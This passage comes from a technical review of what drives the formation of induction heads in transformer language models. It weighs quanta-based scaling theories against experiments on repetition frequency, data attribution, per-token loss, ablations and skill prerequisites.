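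Whether induction heads form depends on more than the useful frequency, which is the repetition frequency (F) times the reliability (R), or the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair. A network trained on data with F = 0.1 and R = 0.9 forms induction heads, but one trained with F = 0.9 and R = 0.1 does not, although in both cases 9 percent of the tokens in the second half complete a repeated pair. The additive model gives each skill a single use frequency. If the useful frequency, the natural candidate, is used for induction, the model can't account for this difference.

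Useful frequency leaves out the cost of copying when the earlier continuation is wrong. It also ignores what the network could predict without copying. Suppose the network already gives the earlier continuation a probability q, based on which tokens generally follow the current one. With induction, it can raise this probability to R and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. The average saving on each token that has occurred before is then

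G = R ln(R/q) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − q))

With a q of 0.05, G is 2.38 nats at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.02 nats at a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying G by the frequency gives the total saving, which is 0.24 nats per token for the network that formed induction heads and 0.02 for the one that did not. This measure matches the asymmetry, and it is a legitimate amendment to the additive model if quanta can differ in how much they help.

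The table compares the two measures at points along the fitted boundary. If a measure determines whether induction heads form, its values should stay constant down its column.

| Frequency | Reliability needed | Useful frequency | Saving in nats per token (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 0.049 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 7.4% | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 14.6% | 0.077 |

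Useful frequency varies sixteenfold along the boundary, while the saving in loss varies about threefold. This improvement depends on q, whose value is only a guess here. The saving varies by a factor of 1.6 if q is 0.1, and sixfold if q is 0.02. The additive model can therefore account for much of the boundary's shape, but only if it ranks skills by the loss they save rather than by how often the network uses them.

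The existence of a boundary is a separate problem, because a skill that reduces loss only slightly should be learned late rather than never. These runs don't show whether formation was late or absent, because the researchers tested whether induction heads form rather than when, and trained every network for a billion tokens. The boundary could just mark the settings at which formation takes that many tokens. Training a few networks with settings just below the boundary for ten times as long would show whether it moves.

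The fitted boundary also doesn't carry over to ordinary text. In web text with a context of 64 tokens, the frequency is 0.17 and the reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary requires a reliability of about 0.3, and the formula predicts a score close to zero, but induction heads still form in networks trained on this text at this context length. The generator imposed repetition only on the second half of each sequence. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability to about 0.23, which is still about three times the actual value.

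One likely reason is that the generator applied the same reliability to every token. In real text, a rare surname is usually followed by the same token, while "the" is followed by a different one almost every time. An average reliability of 7 percent may therefore include a small group of tokens for which copying nearly always works, and a network could learn induction from those. The researchers mention token-specific repetition as an open question. If this explanation is right, even two averages are not enough to describe how useful induction is, and a researcher would have to add up its benefit token by token.

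### Burstiness and the shape of the vocabulary

The idea that repetition has to be concentrated goes back to Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers to label images after a series of labelled examples. A network could solve this task by memorising each class's label in its weights, or by reading the label from the examples in its context. It learned to use the context when the data were bursty, meaning items appeared in clusters instead of evenly over time, and when there were many rare classes. It also relied more on the context when an item's meaning could change.

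Burstiness can change while each item's overall frequency stays the same. Copying helps predict the second occurrence of a name if the first is in the same document, but not if it is in a different one. Making the data burstier raises both frequency and reliability, as the later experiments define them, so the study could not show which mattered. Reddy's experiments on a similar task varied burstiness continuously.

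Chan and colleagues also found that memorising and using the context usually competed, but that a single network could do both if class frequencies were highly skewed. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, as is approximately true of words in natural languages. A network can memorise the few common classes but still needs the context for the many rare ones.

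*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tests the effect of such a distribution on induction heads directly, using fully synthetic languages. Each language is a table of probabilities for which token follows which. The researchers varied three of its properties:

- the overall distribution of tokens, which was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian
- local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token comes next
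- categoriality, meaning that tokens fall into groups whose members tend to be followed by similar tokens, somewhat like nouns and verbs

A language can have categories only if it has local dependency, so there were nine kinds of language. When frequency and reliability were both 0.1, no network formed induction heads. When both were 0.9, every network trained on a language with local dependency formed them, regardless of the distribution or whether the language had categories. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one network formed them, and it was trained on a language with local dependency, categories and a Zipfian distribution.

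The additive model doesn't easily explain why the network trained on the Zipfian language with categories formed induction heads and the one trained on the Zipfian language without them did not. Both languages have the same imposed frequency and reliability, and the next token is about equally hard to predict from the current one (6.21 bits of uncertainty with categories and 6.20 without), so copying should reduce the loss by about the same amount in each. Categories may make some part of the circuit easier to learn. However, this is a single run close to a boundary, where a different random seed might have reversed the result. All four measures of induction identify the same network, but they aren't independent confirmations because they come from the same run.

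Networks trained on languages without local dependency had low prefix-matching scores, even at a frequency and reliability of 0.9. They still scored well on logit attribution, copying accuracy and mean rank, so they had learned to copy in some other way. If the quantum is the ability to copy, these networks had learned it, and prefix-matching scores alone would wrongly suggest that repetition was not enough.

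### When repetition makes a skill easier

So far, more repetition has meant more chances to use induction. It can also make the skill easier to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a model simple enough to analyse. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d components each. The correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the network must learn both the matrix and which vector to attend to.

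At the start, attention is spread evenly over T positions, so the relevant vector gets only 1/T of it and the signal for learning the matrix is weak. Training also doesn't push attention toward that vector until the network has learned something about the matrix. Once it has, learning the matrix and learning where to attend reinforce each other, as in an induction circuit, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

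The researchers then put B copies of the relevant vector in each sequence, so that it received B times as much attention at the start. The length of the plateau closely followed

Plateau = 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49 / B^0.99

Doubling the number of copies, B, halves the wait before the induction head forms. The 1/p rule predicts the same change when a skill becomes twice as frequent, but here the skill's frequency stays constant because every sequence requires it. The extra copies shorten the wait by making the relevant information easier to find. In a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on a more realistic version of the task, the exponent for B was −0.80, so doubling the copies cut the wait by about 43 percent.

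A name that appears five times in a passage of ordinary text gives the network more chances to copy and several places to copy from. So even if a better experiment on natural text found that doubling repetition halves the time to formation, that result alone would not confirm that frequency of use determines when induction heads form. To test this, the experimenter would have to vary the share of sequences with useful repetition while keeping the number of earlier copies in each of those sequences the same.

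Zucchet and colleagues also tested repetition across sequences. With probability p, they replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The predicted plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For vectors with 64 components, using the special vector in half of the sequences cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length. The plateau is also shorter on test sequences without the special vector. Training on one case helps the network learn where to attend, which helps it learn all the others. If each case were a separate quantum, as in the additive model, training less on the other cases should have delayed learning them. The benefit is temporary because learning is slower later on, and more realistic networks can overfit to the repeated case. The formula did not fit the transformer results as well, but repetition across sequences still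 sped up learning.

They then applied the theory to an associative recall task, in which the network sees a list of pairs and has to complete one of them. An induction head solves this task. It formed later when the context held more pairs or the vocabulary was larger, changes that make the task harder without making it less frequent in the data.

### Removing and repeating influential text

Every experiment that precisely controls repetition uses artificial data or selected chunks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead traces induction heads in four small Pythia models to individual samples of ordinary training text. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, code, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

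The researchers then retrained the models without the gradients from the most influential samples, up to about 10 percent of the data. Induction heads formed later or developed more slowly. Repeating the influential samples made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The final scores were all similar. These results are better evidence than the web-text correlation that the data can change when induction heads form. They also fit the additive model, in which a less useful skill comes later but eventually reaches full strength.

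The researchers made a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples as the influential samples, and matched it to them for subject area and predictability. Adding this set helped less than adding the influential samples, so something about those samples besides the number of repeated pairs matters, possibly how the repetition is arranged.

The researchers infer from the even spread of the influential samples over training that induction heads form by steady accumulation, with the jump occurring once the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. This resembles the example rule, but the even spread is weak support for it because developers shuffle their training data, which spreads repetitive passages evenly whatever rule governs learning.

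In the more informative masking experiment, researchers masked 95 percent of the samples between steps 1,400 and 1,500 of Pythia-14M's training, leaving about 51 of the usual 1,024 sequences in each step, and induction kept developing. If progress depended on the number of examples, it should have slowed to a twentieth of its normal rate. If it depended on the number of updates, it should have continued almost as before, provided the optimiser kept the updates at their usual size. The formula for batch size predicts a slowdown between these two, since a batch twenty times smaller requires about three times as many updates. The reported increase is clearly larger than it would be if progress depended on the number of examples, but a single short window can't distinguish between the other two predictions.

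This test does not rule out a threshold on the total number of examples. By step 1,400 the model had processed about 1.4 million samples, and masking removed only about 97,000 further samples, so the total may already have been high enough. But the heads would then have to finish forming with very few further examples, and weights change only in response to gradients from examples. A fixed threshold also conflicts with the batch size results, since networks trained with larger batches needed many more tokens. If there is a threshold, it depends on how the network receives its examples as well as how many it receives.

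## How induction heads change the loss on many tokens at once

In the additive model, learning a quantum lowers the mean loss by the fraction of tokens that use it times the average gain on those tokens. A fall of 0.1 nats could therefore mean a gain of 1 nat on a tenth of all tokens or 0.2 nats on half of them, and those would be very different skills. Separating the two factors requires measuring the loss on individual tokens.

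### An accounting procedure

The researcher first sorts the tokens in a fixed set of test texts into three groups, without using any model. For each token, they find the most recent earlier occurrence of the preceding token. If the same token followed it then, the current token completes a repeated pair. If a different token followed, the current token breaks the pattern. If the preceding token had not appeared earlier, there is nothing to copy.

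The researcher then measures how much each group's mean loss falls between a checkpoint just before induction heads form and one just after. They repeat this on the same training data with a one-layer model, which can't form induction heads but keeps learning other things. One-layer models also have simple copying heads, which favour any token that has already appeared, so this comparison removes the part of the gain that doesn't depend on word order.

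If D is the fall in a group's mean loss, the gain credited to induction is

G(group) = [D(group, deep) − D(group, one-layer)] − [D(nothing to copy, deep) − D(nothing to copy, one-layer)]

The second bracket removes whatever else the deeper model learned in the meantime. The table works through this with invented numbers, in nats.

| Tokens | Share | Fall in two-layer model | Fall in one-layer model | Difference | Gain credited to induction |
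|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated pair | 6% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| Break the pattern | 44% | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Nothing to copy | 50% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

Here the mean loss falls by 0.111 nats more in the two-layer model than in the one-layer model. Induction lowers the loss by 1.60 nats on 6 percent of tokens and raises it by 0.08 nats on another 44 percent, so it accounts for a net 0.061 nats, a little over half of the difference. If its use frequency counts only the tokens it helps, the frequency is 6 percent and the average net gain is about 1.0 nats per token counted. If it counts every token whose prediction changes, the frequency is 50 percent and the average is about 0.12 nats. Michaud and colleagues define the frequency by the tokens that benefit, which favours the 6 percent figure.

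On that definition, induction has about the right frequency for a first quantum. The additive model predicts 7.9 percent, and the share of web-text tokens that complete a repeated pair is 6.3 percent with a context of 1,024 tokens and 8.9 percent with a context of 2,048. This is only loose support, because the measured share changes with context length and the prediction changes with the exponent.

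The procedure can also underestimate the effect of induction, because induction heads respond to more than exact repetition. Olsson and colleagues gave a 40-layer model lines of text that each followed one of four templates and ended with that template's number. At "January bird", one induction head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template. On similar problems, this head put about 65 percent of its attention on the correct positions. Induction may therefore also lower the loss on tokens with no exact pair to copy, and the second bracket would subtract that benefit. In the invented example, 0.061 nats is a cautious estimate and 0.111 a generous one.

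The generous estimate for induction also includes the loss reduction from every other skill that needs two layers. Comparing an ordinary one-layer model with a one-layer model that has smeared keys would mostly avoid this problem, since both lack those other skills, although smeared keys may help with more than induction.

### What the in-context learning score can contribute

The in-context learning score, a rough estimate of the gain, rises by at least 0.25 nats while induction heads form. If this came entirely from 7.9 percent of tokens, each would have to gain 0.25/0.079, or about 3.2 nats. A gain of that size multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 24, for example from 4 percent to nearly 100 percent.

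The estimate is rough partly because the score leaves out any improvement that positions 50 and 500 share. If the loss at position 50 fell by 0.1 nats during the window, the loss at position 500 fell by 0.35 nats, and the gain per token would have to be 4.4 nats.

Repeated pairs are also more common later in the context. The counts for web text imply that roughly 7 percent of tokens near position 500 complete a repeated pair, compared with roughly 2 percent near position 50. If only those tokens benefited, and all by the same amount, the extra 5 percentage points would have to account for the whole increase of 0.25 nats, so each of those tokens would have to improve by 5 nats. That would multiply the probability of the correct token by about 150, which is hard to believe as an average because many repeated pairs are common phrases that a model already predicts well.

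Exact repeated pairs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in the score. The rest could come from inexact matches or other skills the models learned in the same window. The data may also explain part of the difference, because about 10 percent of the text Olsson and colleagues used was Python code, which may be more repetitive than web text.

### Tokens that improve and tokens that get worse

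Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times. " The Dursleys" is four tokens long and appears repeatedly, and the model became much better at predicting its last token. The model became worse at predicting " Potter" the first time " Mrs Potter" appeared, because " Dursley" had followed " Mrs" both times before.

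These changes are what copying should produce. The error is especially informative because a general improvement in the model's knowledge of English wouldn't make " Potter" harder to predict exactly where an earlier pattern breaks. But Olsson and colleagues describe the passage as an anecdote, and it can't show how common either effect is.

They also took a broader sample of 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. At each checkpoint, they listed each model's log-probabilities for these tokens, and they found the two main directions in which the lists varied. The models with more than one layer changed direction during the window, while the one-layer model did not. So the deeper models began to improve on a different mixture of tokens, rather than only faster on the same ones. The additive model predicts such a turn when a network moves on to a new quantum, but so does any theory in which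 the network starts learning something different.

Induction can raise the loss substantially when the copied token is wrong. Suppose a model gives " Dursley" a probability of 5 percent after " Mrs", and induction raises this to 90 percent while shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion. If " Dursley" comes next, the loss falls by ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.9 nats. If anything else comes next, the loss rises by ln(0.95/0.10), or 2.3 nats. Copying this confidently lowers the average loss only if the copied token is correct more than about 44 percent of the time.

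In web text with a context of 64 tokens, copying is right only about 7 percent of the time. A head that copied confidently everywhere would add nearly 2 nats to the loss on every token that follows a recurring one. Useful induction therefore requires a way to copy weakly, or not at all, when a pattern is unreliable.

A defender of the additive model can reply that its equation for the mean loss needs only an average gain. The equation stays the same if the gain differs among tokens that use the same quantum, even if the loss rises on some of them, as long as the average gain is positive.

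This reply works for the mean loss, but the simple prediction for individual tokens no longer holds, because the loss on some tokens that use a quantum will rise when the network learns it. Their loss may fall later, when the network learns when not to copy. That later skill would help little in a network without induction, so its gain depends on the order in which the network learns the two skills.

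### When two skills predict the same token

A different problem arises when two skills help predict the same token. A model can predict " Potter" after " Harry" because it learned the name in training, or because the name appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the logit of " Potter" starts 3 points below the combined score of all the alternatives, and each skill raises it by 3 points. When a token's logit is z points above that combined score, its loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)).

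| Skills available | Lead | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 3.05 |
| Knowledge or induction alone | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both | 3 | 0.05 |

Either skill alone reduces the loss by 2.36 nats, but the two together reduce it by 3.00 instead of 4.71. Their contributions to the logit add exactly, but the reductions in loss don't because the loss can't fall below zero. Whichever skill the network learns second appears to be worth only 0.64 nats.

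The additive model avoids this by assuming that each token depends on at most one quantum. A researcher can again keep the equation by using an average, defining a skill's gain as its average reduction in loss given the skills the network already has. But the gain then depends on the order of learning, which makes ranking skills by usefulness partly circular.

### What happens when researchers remove the heads

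Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from their small models one at a time and measured the in-context learning score. In attention-only models, almost all of the score came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They consider the evidence only suggestive for small models with multi-layer perceptrons. They didn't run the test on their full-scale models because the computation it requires grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads, and each head takes more computation to test.

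The researchers remove a head's output but keep the attention patterns of later heads fixed. An induction head therefore still attends to the right place after they remove the previous-token head it depends on. If they let the patterns change too, removing the previous-token head would disrupt copying, and they could count the same gain toward both heads. This choice therefore affects how much each head appears to contribute and the sum of those contributions.

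Removing most of the other heads seemed to raise the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because some tokens can be predicted either from the context or by ordinary means, so a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction has more tokens left on which the context can help.

In the " Potter" example, suppose the name hasn't appeared by position 50 but has by position 500. A model with both skills has a loss of 0.69 at position 50 and 0.05 at position 500, so its score is 0.64 nats. A model without the stored knowledge has losses of 3.05 and 0.69, so its score is 2.36 nats. The second model's score is more than three times as high, even though its loss is higher at both positions.

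This is direct evidence that skills overlap, and it means that a change in the score doesn't measure how much a head lowers the mean loss. Measuring that requires comparing the loss on each group of tokens with and without the induction heads in the same checkpoint, which needs no one-layer control. The researcher would have to remove the induction heads together, because Singh and colleagues found that when one is removed, the others can largely make up for it.

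Olsson and colleagues also suggest that other heads that work together across layers may form during the same window. Larger models have more room for these heads, which above some size could account for more of the improvement than induction does. The case for induction is stronger at the jump than at the end of training, because what produces the score could change while its value stays constant.

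Later work supports this caution. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates. In 12 language models, performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these function-vector heads had started as induction heads.

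These results are consistent with the ablations in small models, because learning a task from examples is different from having a lower loss late in a text. But induction shouldn't be credited with everything a model learns from its context. The change of function also makes it harder to attribute changes in loss to particular skills, because removing the same head early and late in training can measure two different skills.

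### How the loss is spread over tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on individual tokens in the Pythia models. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, or 3.5 to 6.9 nats. A skill that saves 3 nats per use has to work on tokens that were this hard before the network learned it. Plausible examples are repeated names, not common phrases.

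In the simplest additive model, every token has one of two losses, depending on whether the network has learned the quantum needed to predict that token. The losses should therefore form two clusters. They do in the parity task, but not in the Pythia models. The clusters could be blurred by quanta that lower the loss by different amounts, or by tokens that depend on several quanta.

Most tokens improve at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these polygenic, but concede that a smooth process may explain gradual improvement more simply than the sum of many hidden steps does.

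Some of the sharp drops on tokens that improve at a single model size may be accidents of training. There was only one model of each size, so a token's loss could fall because one model happened to start from better weights. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models per size and checking whether the average loss falls smoothly. However, the average could hide real jumps if the size at which the jump happens varies between runs. Looking at the individual runs as well would help, because if the skill is all or nothing, runs of the same size should have either high or low losses on the token, with few in between.

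The evidence that induction is a discrete skill comes from closely spaced checkpoints and repeated runs. The evidence for these other tokens is weaker, so we can't assume that every token with a sharp scaling curve also depends on a discrete skill.

### What the search for quanta left out

To find quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the direction of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. They used only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means the model gave the correct token a probability above about 90 percent.

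Most of the resulting groups involved predicting the same token for a similar reason. One more abstract group contained different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. On the parity task, where the true frequencies are known, the method found a power-law slope of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. It can therefore find meaningful groups, but it doesn't measure their frequencies accurately.

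The search left out tokens predictable by induction, so it provides no evidence on whether induction is one quantum. If induction tokens had formed one group, that would have supported both the method and the theory. In early experiments they did not group together, which counts against either the method or the theory.

The method itself is plausibly the cause. When an induction head copies " Dursley", the gradient depends partly on what the model has learned about " Dursley" and on which other tokens still have substantial probability. Both differ when the same head copies " Potter", so one circuit could produce gradients that point in many directions. This explanation is incomplete, because the method still grouped number sequences that have different answers.

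The exclusion matters less for the estimated slope. Michaud and colleagues measured the slope between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, so adding one large induction group would move each of those groups down only one rank. If induction tokens were instead scattered over hundreds of groups, adding them could change the slope. The filter was also incomplete because it removed only tokens that completed a repeated triple. A token that completed only a repeated pair could stay in the sample.

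### Repeated tokens begin to affect one another

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* offers another way to test whether tokens rely on something in common. The researchers sample many small changes to a checkpoint's weights and measure the covariance between the losses on two tokens. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, counting one token more heavily in training should lower the loss on the other.

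Researchers sorted tokens from 600 short sequences by their role in the text, such as closing brackets, word endings and tokens that complete a repeated pair. In Pythia-14M, the average influence among the repeated tokens began to change after about 128 steps, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then declined. In their own training run, the influence rose as the induction circuit formed.

This is the kind of link that gradient clustering failed to find. Repeated tokens begin to share something when the circuit forms, even though the words differ. But an average over the whole class can't show that they share only one thing, because it would also rise if the class contained several groups, such as names and code, that each developed their own links.

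The theory behind the study suggests a stricter test. Suppose that, at the transition, a fraction π of the sampled weights have the new skill and the rest do not. If the skill lowers the loss on token i by dᵢ and on token j by dⱼ, the switch contributes this much to their covariance:

Cov(i, j) = π(1 − π) dᵢ dⱼ

The contribution is largest when π is one half. Two repeated names whose losses each fall by 3 nats would then have a covariance of 0.25 × 3 × 3, or 2.25. A name whose loss falls by 3 nats and a token whose loss rises by 1 nat, as that of " Potter" might after " Mrs", would have a covariance of −0.75. A token whose prediction doesn't use the skill would contribute nothing.

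If induction is one unit, a single number for each token should predict the covariances between all pairs of tokens at the jump, after subtracting the covariances that exist without the jump. One number per token will usually not be enough if separate skills appear together. The published averages can't distinguish between these two cases.

The long rise in Pythia-14M is hard to explain by a single switch. Its induction heads emerged around step 1,400 to 1,500, but the links kept strengthening for roughly twenty times as long. One explanation is that the tokens still share a circuit after it forms, so any small change to the circuit affects all of them. Another is that the network keeps improving or extending the skill. Under either explanation, the network keeps learning about repetition after the visible jump ends.

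The researchers also gave repeated patterns more weight in the training data at different points in training. Doing this as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing it earlier. In the solvable version of the additive model, extra examples also affect learning most when the skill is partly developed. The result therefore fits that model better than a rule in which the skill forms once the network has been trained on enough examples.

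### Whether a visible bump fits the theory

A bump in the mean loss is consistent with the additive model, because the earliest quanta affect many tokens even though most quanta affect few. If the first quantum affects 7.9 percent of tokens and lowers the loss on each by 1 nat, the mean loss falls by 0.079 nats. The hundredth affects about 0.05 percent of tokens and would lower the mean by only 0.0005 nats at the same gain per token. That drop would not be visible in the mean loss even if the skill appeared abruptly.

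*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), by Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra, argues that such hidden changes are common. They split changes in the loss by direction in weight space and grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. In tests on arithmetic and natural language, they found groups that corresponded to recognisable skills. This supports the idea that a smooth mean loss can hide many sudden improvements, but it doesn't show that each improvement is indivisible or that the gains are additive.

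The additive model does have trouble explaining why there is only one visible bump. Under the 1/p rule, a quantum half as common lowers the mean by half as much and takes twice as long to do it, so the loss falls a quarter as fast. The overall trend also flattens during training, which makes later changes easier to see. Combining the two effects, the prominence of the k-th quantum relative to the trend is

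k^(−2(α+1)) / k^(−(2α+1)) = 1/k

The second quantum should therefore be half as prominent as the first, and the third one-third as prominent, whatever the value of α. If induction is the first, the second should arrive after about twice as much training. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, it would arrive between about 2 and 6 billion tokens, well before training ended at 10 billion. Yet they found only one place where the loss curve stopped being convex, the induction bump.

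A bump half as prominent might not make the curve non-convex. But these curves do show small disturbances. When the researchers reduced weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) at about 5 billion tokens, every model's loss curve deviated slightly. A second quantum of the predicted size should probably have left some trace too. If induction is further down the list, the problem is worse, because the quanta before it should have left more prominent bumps.

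The bump is easier to explain if skills differ in how abruptly networks learn them, as Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest. Learning common word pairs may lower the loss as much in total as learning induction, but it does so gradually from the start of training. To produce a visible bump, a skill needs both wide use and several parts that depend on each other, and induction has both. The additive model accounts only for how widely a network uses a skill.

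## Quanta models with prerequisites and unequal difficulty

Several recent models keep discrete skills but change the additive model's assumptions about them. In these models, some skills are harder than others, some become learnable only after others, and some compete for the same weight updates. Each change could explain why induction forms later than simpler skills even though it is so widely useful.

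### A rule for learning time

Minniti and colleagues derive their rule from gradient descent. Suppose a network lacks a skill that a fraction p of tokens use, and moving the weights in a certain direction would build it. Let s be the average strength with which those tokens push the weights in that direction. If the other tokens exert no systematic push, a training step with learning rate η moves the weights a distance ηps. If the skill works reliably after a distance d, the number of steps needed is

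T = d / (ηps)

The ratio d/s is the skill's conditional complexity, written κ, so at a fixed learning rate

T ∝ κ/p

Halving the frequency still doubles the learning time, as in the additive model, but so does doubling the difficulty. The complexity is conditional because d and s depend on what the network can already do. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing x⁸. This may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row.

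Some skills may be impossible to learn before others, so the skills form a partial order, which fixes the sequence for only some pairs. At any point, the network can learn only the skills whose prerequisites it has, and it next learns the one with the highest ratio of frequency p to difficulty κ. If two skills are both available, and one is used on 6 percent of tokens with a κ of 600 while the other is used on 0.1 percent with a κ of 1, they take κ/p = 10,000 and 1,000 units of time respectively, so the network learns the rarer skill first.

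In the three-part toy model of Singh and colleagues, every example uses the skill, so p is 1 and κ equals the waiting time. Supplying two of the parts cuts κ from about 98 units to 0.7.

The derivation treats the push s as constant until the network learns the skill, but in the same toy model the push grows more than 2,000-fold as the three numbers rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Assuming the push stays at its starting value gives a wait of 4,900 units, when the actual wait is 98. The gradient at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a skill with several interacting parts.

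### Frequency against difficulty in parity tasks

Minniti and colleagues tested the rule on networks learning parities, where the experimenter knows every skill in advance. One network learned 64 separate two-bit parities whose frequencies were inversely proportional to their rank. The tasks were equally complex, so the network should have learned the more common ones first. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80. In four further runs with different starting weights or a different assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. Frequency clearly affects the order of learning but doesn't fully determine it, even among equally complex skills.

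A second experiment combined skills. Each of 32 tasks depended on one private bit and on a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. The answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. The theory predicts the exact loss at each stage:

- With neither part, the best guess is that the answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits.
- With one part, the answer is certain when that part is 0 and a coin toss when it is 1, which gives an average of 0.5 bits.
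- With both parts, the loss is zero.

In the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the private bit by step 750 and the shared parity by step 12,550, and the loss stayed near 0.5 bits in between. Predicting the height of the plateau is a stricter test than observing two drops. But this was one run on one task, and Minniti and colleagues caution that the loss levels don't show that the network computes the answer from these two parts.

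The order of learning in this run also resembles that of induction. Every example that needed the private bit also needed the shared parity, as did the examples of seven other tasks. The shared parity was therefore used more widely, but it took about 17 times as long to learn, presumably because computing a three-bit parity is harder than reading a single bit.

The results for prerequisites are less clear-cut. When Minniti and colleagues built composite tasks from simpler ones and made both kinds almost equally common, the network learned the simpler task first in all 96 comparisons. When the composite task was five times as common, the network learned it first in 73 of the 96, apparently directly rather than by building on the simpler task. Which skills act as prerequisites can therefore depend on the data as well as on how the skills fit together. In a deeper hierarchy, each extra level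 lengthened the learning time by only about 14 percent after adjusting for frequency.

### Skills that depend on others

Liu and colleagues found a stronger effect in a network learning three equally common tasks. Two were the parities of separate pairs of bits, and the third was the parity of all four bits. The network began to make progress on the third task as soon as it had learned the other two. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. Both versions were equally common and involved the same number of bits, so the network learned the original version sooner because it had already learned the parities of the two pairs.

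In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied a larger combination of tasks, consisting of four separate four-bit parities and the parity of all 16 bits. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks, 27 learned the 16-bit parity within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the 16-bit parity alone learned it.

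This result is hard to reconcile with the additive model. Removing the simpler tasks raised the composite task's share of the data from 20 to 100 percent, which should have made the network learn it five times sooner. The network probably failed because it had to search too many combinations. There are about 640,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has already learned the four-bit parities only has to combine four values.

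Networks with two hidden layers learned the 16-bit parity much faster than those with one, and somewhat more reliably. This fits the idea that one layer computes the parts and the next combines them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler tasks also helped networks with a single hidden layer. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong.

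### Recovering skills from a trained transformer

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a task whose parts, unlike those of parity tasks, they did not specify. A three-layer transformer learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, from 300 examples of up to six digits.

For each prediction, they estimated how much each stretch of training improved it. They then approximated these estimates with 13 candidate quanta. Each candidate either applied to a prediction or did not, and had a curve showing when the network learned it. Three candidates gained most of their strength at the very start of the recorded training, and the rest did so in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

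The on-or-off restriction lost a good deal of information. The candidates accounted for 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer, while the same number of unrestricted components accounted for 75 to 79 percent. Part of the gap exists because a candidate quantum can only help, but about a fifth of the measured effects, weighted by size, were harmful. The same problem would arise with induction, since copying raises the loss wherever a pattern breaks.

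The researchers also built a smaller model out of the 13 candidates. It chose the same word as the transformer 85 percent of the time, but got only 46 percent of whole numbers right, compared with the transformer's 70 percent.

To test the learning rule, Minniti and colleagues estimated each candidate's difficulty, κ, from how widely its updates were spread over the network's weights. Candidates with a higher p/κ were learned earlier, with rank correlations between −0.74 and −0.78 at three levels of detail. But at two of the three levels, difficulty alone correlated with learning time slightly more strongly than p/κ did. The difficulty estimates also came from the same training run as the learning times, so they describe the agreement as a consistency check, not an independent measurement of κ.

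The paper does not test induction heads, natural language or large language models. It mentions induction heads only as an earlier finding that helped motivate the work.

### When skills compete for updates

A skill can also come late because more common skills take up the weight updates. Liu and colleagues describe this with an equation for the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, uᵢ:

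duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

The sum covers all skills, and N₀ stands for wasted updates. Each skill gets a share of a fixed budget, in proportion to its frequency and to how much of it remains to be learned. If no updates are wasted and each skill is far more common than the next, the first skill gets almost the whole budget until the network has learned it, then the second does, and so on. Liu and colleagues call this limiting case the Domino model. Each skill takes the same time to learn in its turn, so the network learns the n-th skill after a total time proportional to n, compared with n^(α+1) under the 1/p rule.

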